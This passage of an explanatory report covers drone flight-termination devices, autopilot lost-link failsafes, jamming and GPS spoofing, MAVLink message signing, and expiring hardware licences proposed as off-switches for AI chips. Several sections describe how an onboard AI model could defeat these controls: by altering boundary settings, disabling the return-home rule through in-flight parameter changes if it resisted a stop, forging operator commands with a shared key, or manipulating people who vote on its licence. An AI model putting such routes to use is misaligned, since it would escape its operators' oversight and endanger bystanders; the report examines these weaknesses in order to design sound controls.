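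exit rate × chance that the device fails = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per flight hour.

In other words, if a fleet of such drones flew 100,000 hours, fewer than 100 would head out of their areas, and fewer than one of those would escape because its device failed. The factor of ten between crashes and escapes is assumed for drones whose design nobody has analysed in detail. It may not hold for a drone that flies itself steadily in the wrong direction, because nothing makes such a drone crash before it leaves its area.

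The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, meaning that a drone trying to escape is no more likely than any other to have a broken termination system. If some faults cause both, the second number has to be the chance that the device fails *given that the drone is already escaping*. Suppose that one escape in ten has a cause that also disables the device, while the device fails 1 time in 100 in the other nine. The combined rate is then

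1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1/9,200 per flight hour,

about eleven times worse than the original figure. Making the device more reliable in the other nine cases would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. This is why EASA puts so much weight on separate receivers, frequencies and position data.

Several shared causes could have disabled both the Airspeeder's flight controller and its kill switch. The two sat in the same box, had been through the same hard landing and were shaken by the same motors. The same small team had built both, and neither was built to a recognised standard. The metal frame could also have weakened both radio signals. Investigators couldn't establish that any of these disabled both systems, but using separate batteries and frequencies didn't protect against them.

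The drone's short history also makes EASA's figures look far too optimistic for this aircraft. The only company pilot authorised to fly it had 18 hours on the type. A double failure expected less than once in 100,000 hours would be extremely unlikely in so short a time. Either the parts were much less reliable than EASA assumes or their failures were linked, but one accident isn't enough evidence to tell which.

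Undetected faults are another problem. EASA gives the device's failure rate per flight hour, but the calculation needs the chance that the device is already broken when someone needs it. If it breaks at a rate of 1 in 100 per hour and nobody notices during a five-hour flying day, the chance that it is broken by the end of the day is nearly 5 in 100. The combined figure at that point is about 5 in 100,000, five times the target. Warning the pilot as soon as the device fails limits how long the drone flies with a broken device, provided the pilot then lands.

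### How much room a falling drone needs

A termination system that works can still drop the drone in the wrong place. EASA's buffer has to cover the distance the drone travels while the crew and equipment react, and then as it descends. The simple method allows three seconds for the reaction.

The CAA had limited the Airspeeder to 11 metres per second and a height of 20 metres. At those limits, and ignoring air resistance, it would travel 22 metres horizontally while falling. The CAA accepted a calculation that included no reaction time. Adding EASA's three seconds gives another 33 metres, or 55 in total, but the safety zone at Goodwood was only 45 metres wide. The drone reached 25 metres per second during the display, which raises the total to about 125 metres, well beyond the viewing platform 30 metres behind the zone. Even a working kill switch might not have protected the guests if the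 pilot had lost control while the drone was heading towards them.

A parachute softens a drone's landing but can let the wind carry it farther. EASA estimates the drift by multiplying wind speed by height, dividing by descent speed, and adding 10%. For example, a drone that opens its parachute at 100 metres and sinks at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second drifts about 176 metres. Without the parachute, a multicopter moving at 15 metres per second would land about 68 metres away, ignoring air resistance, but would hit the ground much harder. The better choice depends on whether people are just outside the area or beneath the drone.

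### Triggers that work without a link

However well designers separate a radio-triggered device from the flight controls, a drone that is out of contact still needs a trigger on board.

| Trigger | Works with no link? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person sends a command | No | Needs radio contact and a quick decision |
| The termination receiver stops hearing its transmitter | Yes | A brief loss of signal can bring down a healthy drone |
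| The drone leaves its permitted area | Yes | Needs reliable position data |
| The drone tilts too far for too long | Yes | Misses a drone that flies steadily the wrong way |

The second trigger is a watchdog for the radio link, similar to what the AAIB wanted for the Airspeeder. Azur Drones described the tilt trigger to EASA as one way to cut a drone's motors. That trigger probably wouldn't have stopped the Airspeeder, which stayed level as it climbed away. A trigger that enforced the 20-metre height limit could have ended the flight within seconds.

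The boundary trigger best suits drones that run an onboard model offline. These drones may spend most of a flight out of contact on purpose, so a device that ended the flight at every loss of signal would make them useless. But the boundary trigger, like a rocket's boundary rule, checks only position, so the drone can still fly into someone inside its permitted area.

As on a rocket, the model could defeat such a segregated device only if it had access to the device's settings, position data or output. But EASA wrote its requirements for equipment faults, and its checklist does not cover whether software on the flight computer could change the boundary. A designer who wants protection against the AI has to check that as well.

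Position data is harder to get for drones that fly in tunnels or buildings, where satellite signals don't reach. A draft European standard from August 2023, available through iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, lets a device that loses its normal position fix estimate its position from motion sensors for a limited time. After that, the automatic trigger switches off until the fix returns, whereas a rocket's green-time rule would end the flight. The drone rule avoids dropping a working aircraft on people because of a poor satellite signal. But a drone that has lost both its position and its link then has no working termination trigger, and its behavior depends on the autopilot.

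### European and US rules in 2026

The standard, EN 4709-006, covers the means to terminate flight on drones in the European classes C5 and C6. The final draft went to a formal vote in April 2026, with publication scheduled for 30 August. Following the standard is voluntary, but a drone that meets a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements.

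The 2023 draft keeps much of EASA's approach, including 10 activations on the ground and 20 in flight, but departs from the AAIB's advice on what should happen if the kill switch fails. The AAIB would have preferred a relay that then cut the Airspeeder's power. Under the draft, losing the termination system must not by itself end the flight. Both positions make sense in their settings, because the AAIB was considering a large drone over cleared ground, where a needless crash would have destroyed only the aircraft. Over a street, a drone that fell whenever its safety device broke would be a hazard. The draft's approach is safe only if the pilot learns of the fault and lands, which the Airspeeder's crew had no means of doing.

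Pilots may hesitate to end a flight because they fear destroying the drone, so the draft also requires C5 drones to have some means of softening the impact. This should make the decision easier, though operators will still have an interest in saving an expensive aircraft.

The standard does not cover security, including IT security. Its tests measure whether a device responds to the correct termination command but not whether it rejects a forged one, so a device that accepts forged commands could still pass every test.

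EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) also introduced version 2.5 of SORA, the wider risk assessment that determines how much containment a flight needs, while leaving version 2.0 in force. The drone website Eudroneport describes low, medium and high levels of containment in the new version, and the trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that it relaxes some of the containment requirements. The 2022 method belongs to version 2.0, where EASA lists it as adopted for enhanced containment.

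In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, to replace most of these case-by-case approvals. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA accepts. As in Europe, safety would depend partly on how carefully those declarations are checked.

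## What drone autopilots do when the radio link is lost or jammed

A drone without a separate termination device depends on its autopilot when its radio link fails. The public manuals for ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots, describe in detail how each autopilot responds to a lost link. An onboard model usually steers only by sending targets to the autopilot, so the autopilot's lost-link rule can end the model's control of the aircraft if the operator has left the rule switched on.

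### Detecting silence

When a radio link fails, messages stop arriving without warning. The autopilot therefore runs a watchdog timer for each link and treats the link as lost if no message arrives before the timer runs out.

A drone's autopilot can have several links to monitor for timeouts. The pilot's hand controller sends stick positions many times a second. The ground station, a program on a laptop or tablet for planning and following flights, sends a regular heartbeat message. A third link connects the autopilot to any separate computer that steers the drone. PX4 calls this "offboard" control, even when the computer is mounted on the drone, as it would be if it ran an onboard AI model.

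PX4's *Parameter Reference* lists the default for each of these. The table shows them alongside the defaults for ArduPilot, which has different manuals for different types of aircraft.

| Autopilot | Link | Silence before the link counts as lost | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 | Hand controller | 0.5 seconds | Hold for 5 seconds, then return |
| PX4 | Ground station | 10 seconds | None |
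| PX4 | Steering computer | 1 second | Hand control to the pilot's sticks |
| ArduPilot, aeroplanes | Hand controller | A short delay, then a longer one | Circle, then return |
| ArduPilot, multicopters | Ground station | 5 seconds | Depends on the operator's settings |

The timeout for the hand controller has to be short because PX4 keeps flying on the last stick position until the timeout ends. A drone moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in half a second. The timeout for the ground station link can be longer when the drone is flying a stored mission, because it doesn't need constant messages from the ground station.

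PX4's default response to losing the ground station link matters most for drones that fly without a hand controller, because that link is their only connection to a person. Unless someone changes the default, such a drone continues flying as before when the link is lost.

The timer can also miss a failure. Some cheap receivers respond to a lost signal by repeating the last stick positions, and ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns that the autopilot then cannot detect that the pilot has lost control. A link can also fail in only one direction, so that the autopilot still receives heartbeats while the operator's screen shows no contact. The lost-link rule does not trigger in that case. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes an optional setting for aeroplanes that also triggers the rule when the radio reports that the ground has stopped receiving.

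According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the multicopter failsafe for losing contact with the ground station stays inactive, whatever the settings, if no ground station ever connected. An operator who launches a drone offline under the control of an onboard model may wrongly assume that this failsafe is protecting it.

The designers also had to avoid false alarms. In 2014, ArduPilot's developers discussed triggering the multicopter rule after five seconds without contact with a ground station, even if nobody was using the station to steer. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, objected that this would cause unexpected returns and landings, since a user who connected a ground station and later unplugged it would send the drone home.

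### Continue, hold, return, land or terminate

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the possible responses from least to most severe: doing nothing, issuing a warning, holding, returning, landing, stopping the motors and full flight termination. If two rules trigger at once, PX4 takes the more severe response. For example, a drone set to return when it loses the pilot's controller and to land when it loses the ground station will land if it loses both.

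Before most of these responses, PX4 holds the drone in place for five seconds so that the pilot can notice and step in. By default, a multicopter that loses the signal from its hand controller flies on for half a second, hovers for five seconds, and then flies home.

Holding is the mildest response that interrupts the flight. To hold, a rover parks, a multicopter hovers and keeps draining its battery, and an aeroplane circles because it can't stop in the air. On ArduPilot aeroplanes, circling also changes the direction the aircraft faces, which may be enough to restore the signal.

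Circling has its own risks. In *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, a post on PX4's user forum, a pilot describes losing a custom-built 7.5 kg aeroplane after its telemetry link failed during a mission and the lost-link rule switched it to hold. According to the pilot, the autopilot cut the throttle to zero as the aircraft banked into its circle, and the heavy airframe lost speed, stalled and crashed. Nobody else appears to have investigated. If the pilot is right, the aircraft was flying normally until the lost-link rule took effect. The pilot planned to turn the rule off so that the next aircraft would continue its mission, and to raise the minimum throttle.

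Returning brings the aircraft back to someone who can handle it, but requires a known position, enough battery and a clear route. Landing immediately requires less, but the aircraft may come down on a road or in a lake. Stopping the motors makes a multicopter fall immediately. PX4's flight termination goes further by setting every output to a preset value, which can release a parachute. PX4 ships with a software lock that prevents some automatic triggers, such as leaving the permitted area, from terminating a flight. The operator must remove the lock for those triggers to work.

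The autopilots also differ in what they do when the link comes back. An ArduPilot multicopter stays in its emergency mode until someone changes the mode, so a few seconds of interference can end a mission. An ArduPilot aeroplane goes back to what it was doing if the link returns during its first, short response. If it has already started for home, it keeps going until the pilot takes over.

### ArduPilot's advanced failsafe

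ArduPilot also has a much harsher set of failsafe rules, written for the Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition. According to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, ordinary failsafes are meant to save the aircraft, whereas the competition's rules were meant to keep it inside a defined block of airspace, even if that meant crashing it on purpose. The feature is for aeroplanes, is off by default and suits only flights that follow a stored mission.

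It covers five types of event:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The aircraft leaves its permitted area | Termination |
| Its altitude, measured by air pressure, exceeds the limit | Termination |
| The barometer fails for 5 seconds | Termination, unless the operator allows GPS height as a substitute |
| All GPS receivers lose their position fix for 3 seconds | Jump to a part of the mission written for this case |
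| No ground-station heartbeat arrives for 10 seconds | Jump to a part of the mission written for this case |

When an aircraft's barometer fails, GPS height can be used instead, but with a safety margin because it is less accurate than the pressure reading that other aircraft in the area use. ArduPilot suggests a margin of 200 metres. Under the competition's 2014 limit of 914 metres, the aircraft would then have to stay below 714 metres by GPS.

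The last two events lead to a planned detour because the aircraft still has one safeguard left. A person can still end the flight over the link if GPS is lost, and the autopilot can still tell whether the aircraft is inside its area if the link is lost. If both are lost, neither safeguard works, and the autopilot can be set to terminate the flight at once. The operator can also limit how many times the aircraft may resume its mission after a loss, with losses less than 30 seconds apart counted as one.

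Losing the signal from the pilot's hand controller is a separate condition with its own setting. Under the competition's rules, the flight ended after 1.5 seconds without that signal, while PX4's default is to hover and then fly home.

To terminate a flight, the autopilot switches off the throttle and pushes every control surface to its limit, which puts the aeroplane into a spin. Aircraft that can also land vertically can land immediately instead. Once termination starts, nobody can reverse it. To guard against accidental termination, ArduPilot requires the operator to enter a specific confirmation value beforehand. Without it, the autopilot only displays a message that it would have terminated the flight, which is useful for rehearsals.

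These rules run as software on the main processor, so a crash of that software would disable them. ArduPilot's standard aeroplane failsafe has the same weakness, and its manual lists faulty autopilot software among the problems it will not detect. The advanced version partly fixes this with a second microcontroller on the autopilot board, which handles the board's inputs and outputs. When the operator has enabled termination, the main processor configures this chip in advance to end the flight if the two lose contact. This covers both a software crash and a failure of the main processor itself.

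The second microcontroller is only partly segregated because it shares a board with the processor it monitors, so a power failure or a hard knock could disable both. It also relies on the main processor to detect that the aircraft has left its area. EASA's method for drones in Europe has stricter requirements, including separate position data for an automatic trigger. ArduPilot also supports an external safety board. The autopilot sends the board a pulse ten times a second and can signal on another wire when it starts a termination. Like other watchdogs, the chip and the pulse can't reveal a bad plan while the main processor is still running.

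### A drone that carries on by default

According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, the DeltaQuad Evo Tactical, a commercial drone, returns by default after 60 seconds without telemetry, unless it is flying a mission plan, in which case it continues the mission by default. DeltaQuad chose this because it expects the drone to lose communication when flying with its "stealth switch" on.

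The switch presumably silences the drone's own radio so that nobody can track its transmissions. If the drone flew home whenever it lost the link, every stealth flight would end after a minute. Ordinary survey drones have a milder version of this problem. Hills and distance often interrupt their links, and a drone that turned back at each gap would never finish a long route. An aircraft in steady flight may also be safer if nothing forces it into a sudden manoeuvre, as the forum crash suggests. Makers of armed drones also have to plan for an enemy jamming the link.

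Even the 60-second delay leaves a lot of room. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres before the rule triggers.

DeltaQuad also warns about pausing the drone in flight with the rule disabled. If the link then fails, the pilot can't send the second command needed to complete the stop that the pause began, and the drone circles until the link returns or the battery runs low.

When a drone loses its link and continues its mission plan, what it can do is fairly limited, because the plan is a finite list of points that a person chose. An onboard model that picks its own route or targets has no such list, so a drone that is set to continue under its control does whatever the model computes next until the battery runs out.

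By default, a PX4 drone with a hand controller turns for home about five seconds after flying out of the controller's range. To let a model work beyond that range, the operator has to change this default, and PX4 allows exemptions for particular modes, including offboard control. Even with that exemption, if the model's computer stops sending signals for a second, PX4 switches to a mode controlled by the pilot's sticks. The exemption doesn't cover that mode, so the lost controller link should then trigger a return.

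### What jamming gains an outsider

A radio receiver can pick out a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with the background noise. Jamming raises the noise until the receiver can't recover the message. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the jammer doesn't need to read or imitate the messages.

Jamming can block a stop command, leaving an operator who sees the drone misbehaving unable to intervene. It can also cause a stop, because the autopilot can't distinguish deliberate interference from a hill or a broken antenna and applies its lost-link rule in each case. What an outsider gains by jamming therefore depends on the lost-link rule the operator chose before takeoff.

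| Lost-link rule | What the outsider gains | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | No immediate effect on the flight | Any means of stopping the drone remotely |
| Hold | A drone stuck in one place until its battery runs low | Time, and possibly the drone |
| Return | An abandoned mission, and perhaps a drone to follow to its operator | The mission |
| Land | A drone on the ground at a place the outsider influenced | The mission, and possibly the drone |
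| Terminate | A crash at a time the outsider chose | The drone, and the safety of anyone below |

A "continue" rule can turn out badly even without an attacker, as the Airspeeder's long climb at Goodwood showed. More severe rules can cause problems when the link drops for innocent reasons. Suppose a drone harmlessly loses contact for more than ten seconds on one flight in fifty. If the rule is to land, the operator has to go and retrieve the drone each time this happens. If the rule is to terminate the flight, the operator loses a drone each time. Termination may be acceptable over an empty competition range but would be reckless over a town.

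### When the drone doesn't know where it is

Jamming can also drown out signals from positioning satellites, such as GPS, because they are faint by the time they reach the ground. A drone that doesn't know its position can't work out the way home.

To return home, a drone running PX4 needs a valid global position, meaning its place on the map, and a recorded home point. If it lacks either, PX4 tries to land, which requires only a local position, such as an estimate of movement from a downward-facing camera. A multicopter with no position estimate descends, and the wind can carry it sideways. ArduPilot multicopters also land instead of returning when GPS is unusable. If interference affects both the radio link and GPS, a drone set to return may therefore land somewhere unplanned.

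Aeroplanes can keep going for longer. After 20 seconds without GPS, an ArduPilot aeroplane switches to dead reckoning until GPS comes back, estimating its position from speed, heading and elapsed time. Errors add up, so if its wind estimate is wrong by 2 metres per second, the aircraft will be about 600 metres from where it should be after five minutes. That may be close enough to regain a radio link, but not to land on a runway.

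Spoofing is harder to detect than jamming because a false GPS signal keeps giving the autopilot a position that looks valid, so no timer runs out and no fallback starts. The drone may then return to the wrong place, or leave its permitted area while its software still places it inside. But under ArduPilot's advanced failsafe, a false position outside the boundary would make a healthy aircraft crash itself.

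An autopilot can look for contradictions between sensors. PX4 can compare two GPS receivers and raise an alarm if their positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically for two seconds in flight. By default it only warns the operator, who won't see the warning if the link is down. The check would detect a faulty receiver or a false signal that misled only one receiver, but not a false signal that shifted both by the same amount. To detect that, the drone needs an independent source such as motion sensors or a camera.

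An outsider can also spoof a "land" or "continue" command. Signing commands counters this attack, but a signed command still can't get through a jammed link.

### Stopping on silence or carrying on

Anyone who can jam the radio link can stop a drone that is programmed to stop when it loses the link, but a drone that keeps going without the link may be impossible to stop. No lost-link rule avoids this tradeoff, because the autopilot can detect only that the signal is missing.

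Whether a drone should land or keep flying when it loses its link depends on which mistake would do more harm. For a small drone photographing roofs, landing is the sensible default, because an unnecessary landing does little harm and a drone that no one can recall could hurt someone. The choice is less clear for a drone carrying medicine over a forest. Finishing a fixed route may be safer than landing among trees, particularly if few people are below.

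Limits that don't depend on the link can make continuing a flight without it less dangerous. PX4 has a maximum flight time, after which the drone returns home even if the command link is jammed. A boundary on the map also works, as long as the drone knows its position. PX4's development version adds a second boundary inside the main one, so that the drone can hold at the inner boundary and terminate its flight only if it crosses the outer one. The gap between them has to cover the drone's stopping distance, plus an allowance for wind and position errors. A multicopter flying at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/2a to stop, which is 24 metres at 12 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared.

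These limits suit an onboard model better than a choice between stopping and continuing, because they cap how long and how far the model can act alone. But neither the time limit nor the inner boundary is on by default. PX4 also only warns about a low battery by default, although its manual recommends that the drone return and then land. If PX4's lost-link rules are turned off and these defaults are left unchanged, a drone out of contact could fly until its battery could no longer keep it in the air.

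The operator makes nearly all of these choices. In ArduPilot, an invalid value for the multicopter's hand-controller rule makes the drone land, and an invalid value for the ground-station rule makes it return, but an operator can still deliberately select "disabled". DeltaQuad notes that many local laws require drones to return after losing the link, but its software still offers the other options.

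A manufacturer can prevent the operator from changing how a drone responds to a lost link. *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, an older list from the US drone maker Skydio, marks this setting as read-only and sets it to "return". In a later list that covers the X10D model, Skydio lets the operator change it from "return" to "disabled" and marks it for replacement by a newer setting. Fixing the response protects bystanders from a careless operator, but it also makes the drone useless for jobs such as tunnel inspection, where it has to work out of contact.

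The same settings are a weak point if the AI itself might resist a stop. Operators can end an ArduPilot flight by changing a setting over the link, so the autopilot evidently accepts some changes in the air. If the computer running the onboard model also has permission to make such changes, the model could turn off the rule meant to bring the drone home.

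## Signed commands and permissions that expire

If an autopilot obeyed every "land now" message it received, anyone with a suitable radio could bring down the drone. They could also cancel a landing the operator had ordered.

Many drones, including those that run ArduPilot or PX4, exchange messages with ground stations in a format called MAVLink. MAVLink 2 lets the sender sign each message by attaching a code that only a holder of the right key can produce.

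### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

The ground station and the drone each hold a copy of the same secret key, which is 32 bytes long. Under the official specification, MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender joins the key, the message and a timestamp together and feeds the result into SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different number, and there is no practical way to work back to the key. The sender keeps the first 48 bits as the signature and adds 13 bytes to the end of the message:

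| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 8 bits | Identifies the radio or cable that carries the message |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | Counts units of 10 microseconds since 1 January 2015 |
| Signature | 48 bits | Shows that the sender held the key and that nobody has altered the message |

The drone does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the result differs from the signature. The message never contains the key. A 48-bit signature is short by cryptographic standards, but it has about 281 trillion possible values, so someone sending 1,000 random guesses a second would need nearly 9,000 years, on average, to find a correct one.

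An outsider without the key can still record a genuine message and send it again later. The signature on the copy would still be correct, so a "resume mission" command from Monday could undo a stop on Tuesday. To prevent this, every message from a given sender on a given link must carry a later timestamp than the one before it. The drone discards any message that doesn't, and any message more than one minute behind its own clock. It tracks timestamps separately for each link, because a message sent over a slow telemetry radio can arrive after a newer one sent over wifi.

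This protection depends on the drone's clock being right. Many small autopilots don't know the time when they start up, so the specification advises them to save the latest timestamp at least once a minute and never to start from an earlier one. PX4 falls short of this, according to its *MAVLink Message Signing*. It saves the time when someone installs a key and again at an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time after a restart is therefore typically from the day someone installed the key, which weakens the protection against old messages.

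PX4 also ships with signing switched off. Even with signing on, the drone accepts every message until someone installs a key. PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so an attacker with only a radio can't replace it. A few safety messages, such as warnings about nearby aircraft, are accepted unsigned because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. Signing doesn't encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read what the drone sends.

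### A genuine command can still fail to arrive

A valid signature shows that a holder of the key sent the message. It can't get the message through a jammed link.

Signing can also make a genuine stop command fail. Suppose the operator's laptop breaks and a colleague tries to land the drone from another one. The drone will ignore the second laptop's commands if it doesn't have the key, or if its clock is two minutes slow, at least until the laptop receives a signed message from the drone and moves its clock forward, as the specification says it should. The designer could let the drone obey unsigned stop commands, but then any stranger could stop it.

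MAVLink lets a ground station accept incorrectly signed messages for purposes such as finding a lost drone whose key has been corrupted, provided the screen makes it very obvious that the connection is unsafe.

### One key for a whole fleet

MAVLink's signatures are symmetric: the same key creates and checks them. Any device that can verify a stop command can therefore also forge one.

A stolen key matters most when many machines share it. PX4 stores the key on a memory card in the drone, and its manual warns that anyone who can get at the card can read it. If an operator's 200 drones share a key, a thief who takes one can sign commands to the other 199. The operator then has to visit each of them with a USB cable to install a new key, and until that is done, a valid signature is weak evidence that a command came from the operator. In 2025, security researchers reported weaknesses of this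 general kind in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Giving each drone its own key means that a thief who takes one gets only that drone's key. Operators may still prefer a shared key because it lets any laptop command any drone. MAVLink's standard C and Python software also supports only one key per link, which makes separate keys awkward when several drones share a radio channel.

MAVLink signing was built to keep outsiders away from the drone, and it does little against software already on board. The computer that runs an onboard model usually sends MAVLink messages to the autopilot, so it needs a key if the autopilot requires signatures. If it holds the same key as the ground station, software on it could produce messages that the autopilot can't distinguish from the operator's. Connecting the computer by USB doesn't obviously help, because PX4 accepts new keys over USB and, in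 one of its two signing modes, accepts unsigned messages over USB too.

Public-key signatures avoid the sharing problem. The signer keeps a private key, and each machine holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Someone who opens up one machine therefore finds nothing that would help them forge a command to another. The proposals for licensing AI chips mostly rely on this kind of signature.

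### Permission instead of a stop command

A signed stop command has to reach the machine, and whoever has the machine may not want it to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for building rules into AI chips, argues that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block any "stop" signal, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The machine works only while its permission is valid, so the owner can't keep it running by blocking the link, because the permission then runs out without being renewed.

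A signed permission that expires works like a dead man's control, which stops a machine when the operator lets go. The robot or drone stops unless it receives a new signed permission before the old one expires. Each permission lasts for days, whereas a dead man's control stops the machine within a fraction of a second of being released.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the simplest detailed version, known as offline licensing. A licence is a small file with three main contents: the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts it up, contains the matching public key and does the following:

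1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the signature is genuine, that the allowance is reasonable and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
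5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under seven days.

None of these steps requires the chip to be connected to a network. The owner of a chip in an isolated building can email the chip's identity number to the regulator and carry the licence in by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls offline licensing a "pause button" for AI, also allows licences to be delivered on physical media.

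The chip needs to record used licences somewhere its owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using the tiny one-way fuses that many chips already contain, but there may be only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and burned one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of use. With fewer fuses, each licence would have to last longer, so the off-switch would take longer to work.

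*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that needs no stored serial numbers. It scatters thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit sends out a new random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so it can reject old licences without a clock. Each circuit also does a simple but essential job, such as routing data, and stops when its own allowance reaches zero. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand circuits would take up only about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2022.

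When a permission expires, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider this option, along with meters that count energy or memory traffic instead of clock cycles. They cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor they already have. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing AI workloads by degrees, using controls that the model can't reach, because many threats don't require a complete halt and a full kill switch would disrupt other work on the same system.

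### Who decides on renewal

Petrie leaves the choice of regulator open but argues that chip makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, since refusing a customer is bad publicity. They could still distribute licences that the regulator has signed. Several regulators could also share the power to approve licences, so that each licence would need signatures from, say, two thirds of them.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an AI agent affects help decide whether it gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. Supporters and objectors each spend a special currency. The scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum, which gives more weight to numbers of people than to wealth. In the paper's example, five supporters who spend 4 units each have a combined score of 100, while one objector who spends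 36 units has a score of 36. The agent gets the licence if support exceeds opposition by a set margin, and the group decides again when the licence expires. No vote can raise the amount of computing above a separately certified safety limit.

Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, which they think no market should authorise. They also leave a large problem unsolved, because an AI that can't forge a licence might still manipulate the people who vote on it.

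### Built for data centres

These licensing schemes are designed mainly for data-centre chips, and none sets out a licence for the computer in a robot or drone.

Petrie's 2024 design uses the H100, a data-centre chip, as its example, and the 2025 design is meant to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. O'Gara and colleagues want such mechanisms to target the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. They see this narrow scope as an advantage because high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would hardly affect anyone else. But robots generally carry smaller modules, like the Nvidia one that Ukrainian officials found in a Russian drone.

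*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip with an expired licence could fall back on basic rules that always permit small-scale computing, on the grounds that bad actors can get small amounts of unrestricted computing power anyway. It also suggests letting authorities permanently approve particular models as safe to run. A robot with a single chip and an approved model could therefore keep working after its licence expired.

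*Provably safe systems* (2023) offers a vision more than a design. It argues that every sensitive device, including military drones, should run only on hardware that checks mathematical proofs of safety. It also proposes programs with built-in expiry dates, and chips that need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to keep operating. Whoever issues the tokens could shut down every system that depends on them by stopping the supply. The paper compares this to bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, which die if they escape from the laboratory. It doesn't work out how a drone should behave when its tokens run out in flight.

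What happens when a licence expires matters more for a moving machine than for a server, because a moving machine can fall or crash when its computer stops. If the licence expires on the chip that runs a drone's AI, the autopilot may be able to take over, as PX4 does after a second without commands. If the same chip also processes the camera images the drone needs to land, or keeps a walking robot balanced, the expiry itself could cause an accident. A meter that counts clock cycles can reach zero at any moment, including while a robot is crossing a road.

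Even for data centres, most of this has only been proposed. Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of controls built into chips as low, their grade for ideas without functional prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement embedded in hardware as largely theoretical, and notes that new chips take years to design and longer to displace old ones. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, because the H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features, such as refusing to start with altered or outdated firmware. Petrie expected a version built into the hardware to take two to four years.

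### The case for control without a connection

Supporters see licensing as a way to keep some control over hardware after it is sold. A smuggled or stolen chip stops working when its licence runs out, wherever it is. A regulator that discovers a type of AI is dangerous can stop renewing licences without having to find the machines. Honest owners would also give up less privacy than under live monitoring, since a chip can check a licence without reporting what it is computing.

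The argument is stronger for AI that people can download. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free tools already let people run such models on ordinary computers, outside any cloud provider's monitoring. Once a model has spread, nobody can recall it. Gomes argues for putting safeguards in the hardware, so that models can circulate freely while the chips that run them remain under some control. A model running onboard a robot is also beyond the reach of cloud monitoring and recall.

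Chip makers might also gain. Petrie suggests that if chips would stop working without a licence, governments could allow their sale to customers whom export controls now exclude.

A licence is nevertheless a slow way to stop a machine. Suppose each licence lasts seven days and the owner renews it daily. An honest owner who loses contact with the regulator can keep using the machine for about a week, but so can a thief. Shortening the licence to an hour would stop the thief sooner, but also every honest owner whose connection was down for an hour. Owners might also stockpile unused licences, which is why Petrie wants chips to prove that they have used their old ones before the regulator issues more. No licence length gives the split-second response of an emergency stop, so a robot about to hit someone needs a different mechanism.

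### Clocks, physical access and stolen keys

A permission that ends on a certain date needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. Machines often take the time from GPS, which an outsider can spoof, or from a battery-powered clock that the owner can access. Petrie avoids the problem by counting clock cycles, but a licence that measures use has no end date. In the 2024 design, switching a chip off cancels the rest of the licence in use, but unused licences stay valid, so a drone with one stored could sit in a warehouse for a year and still fly. Tampering with the meter could also extend the allowance. Petrie suggests having several meters check one another and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

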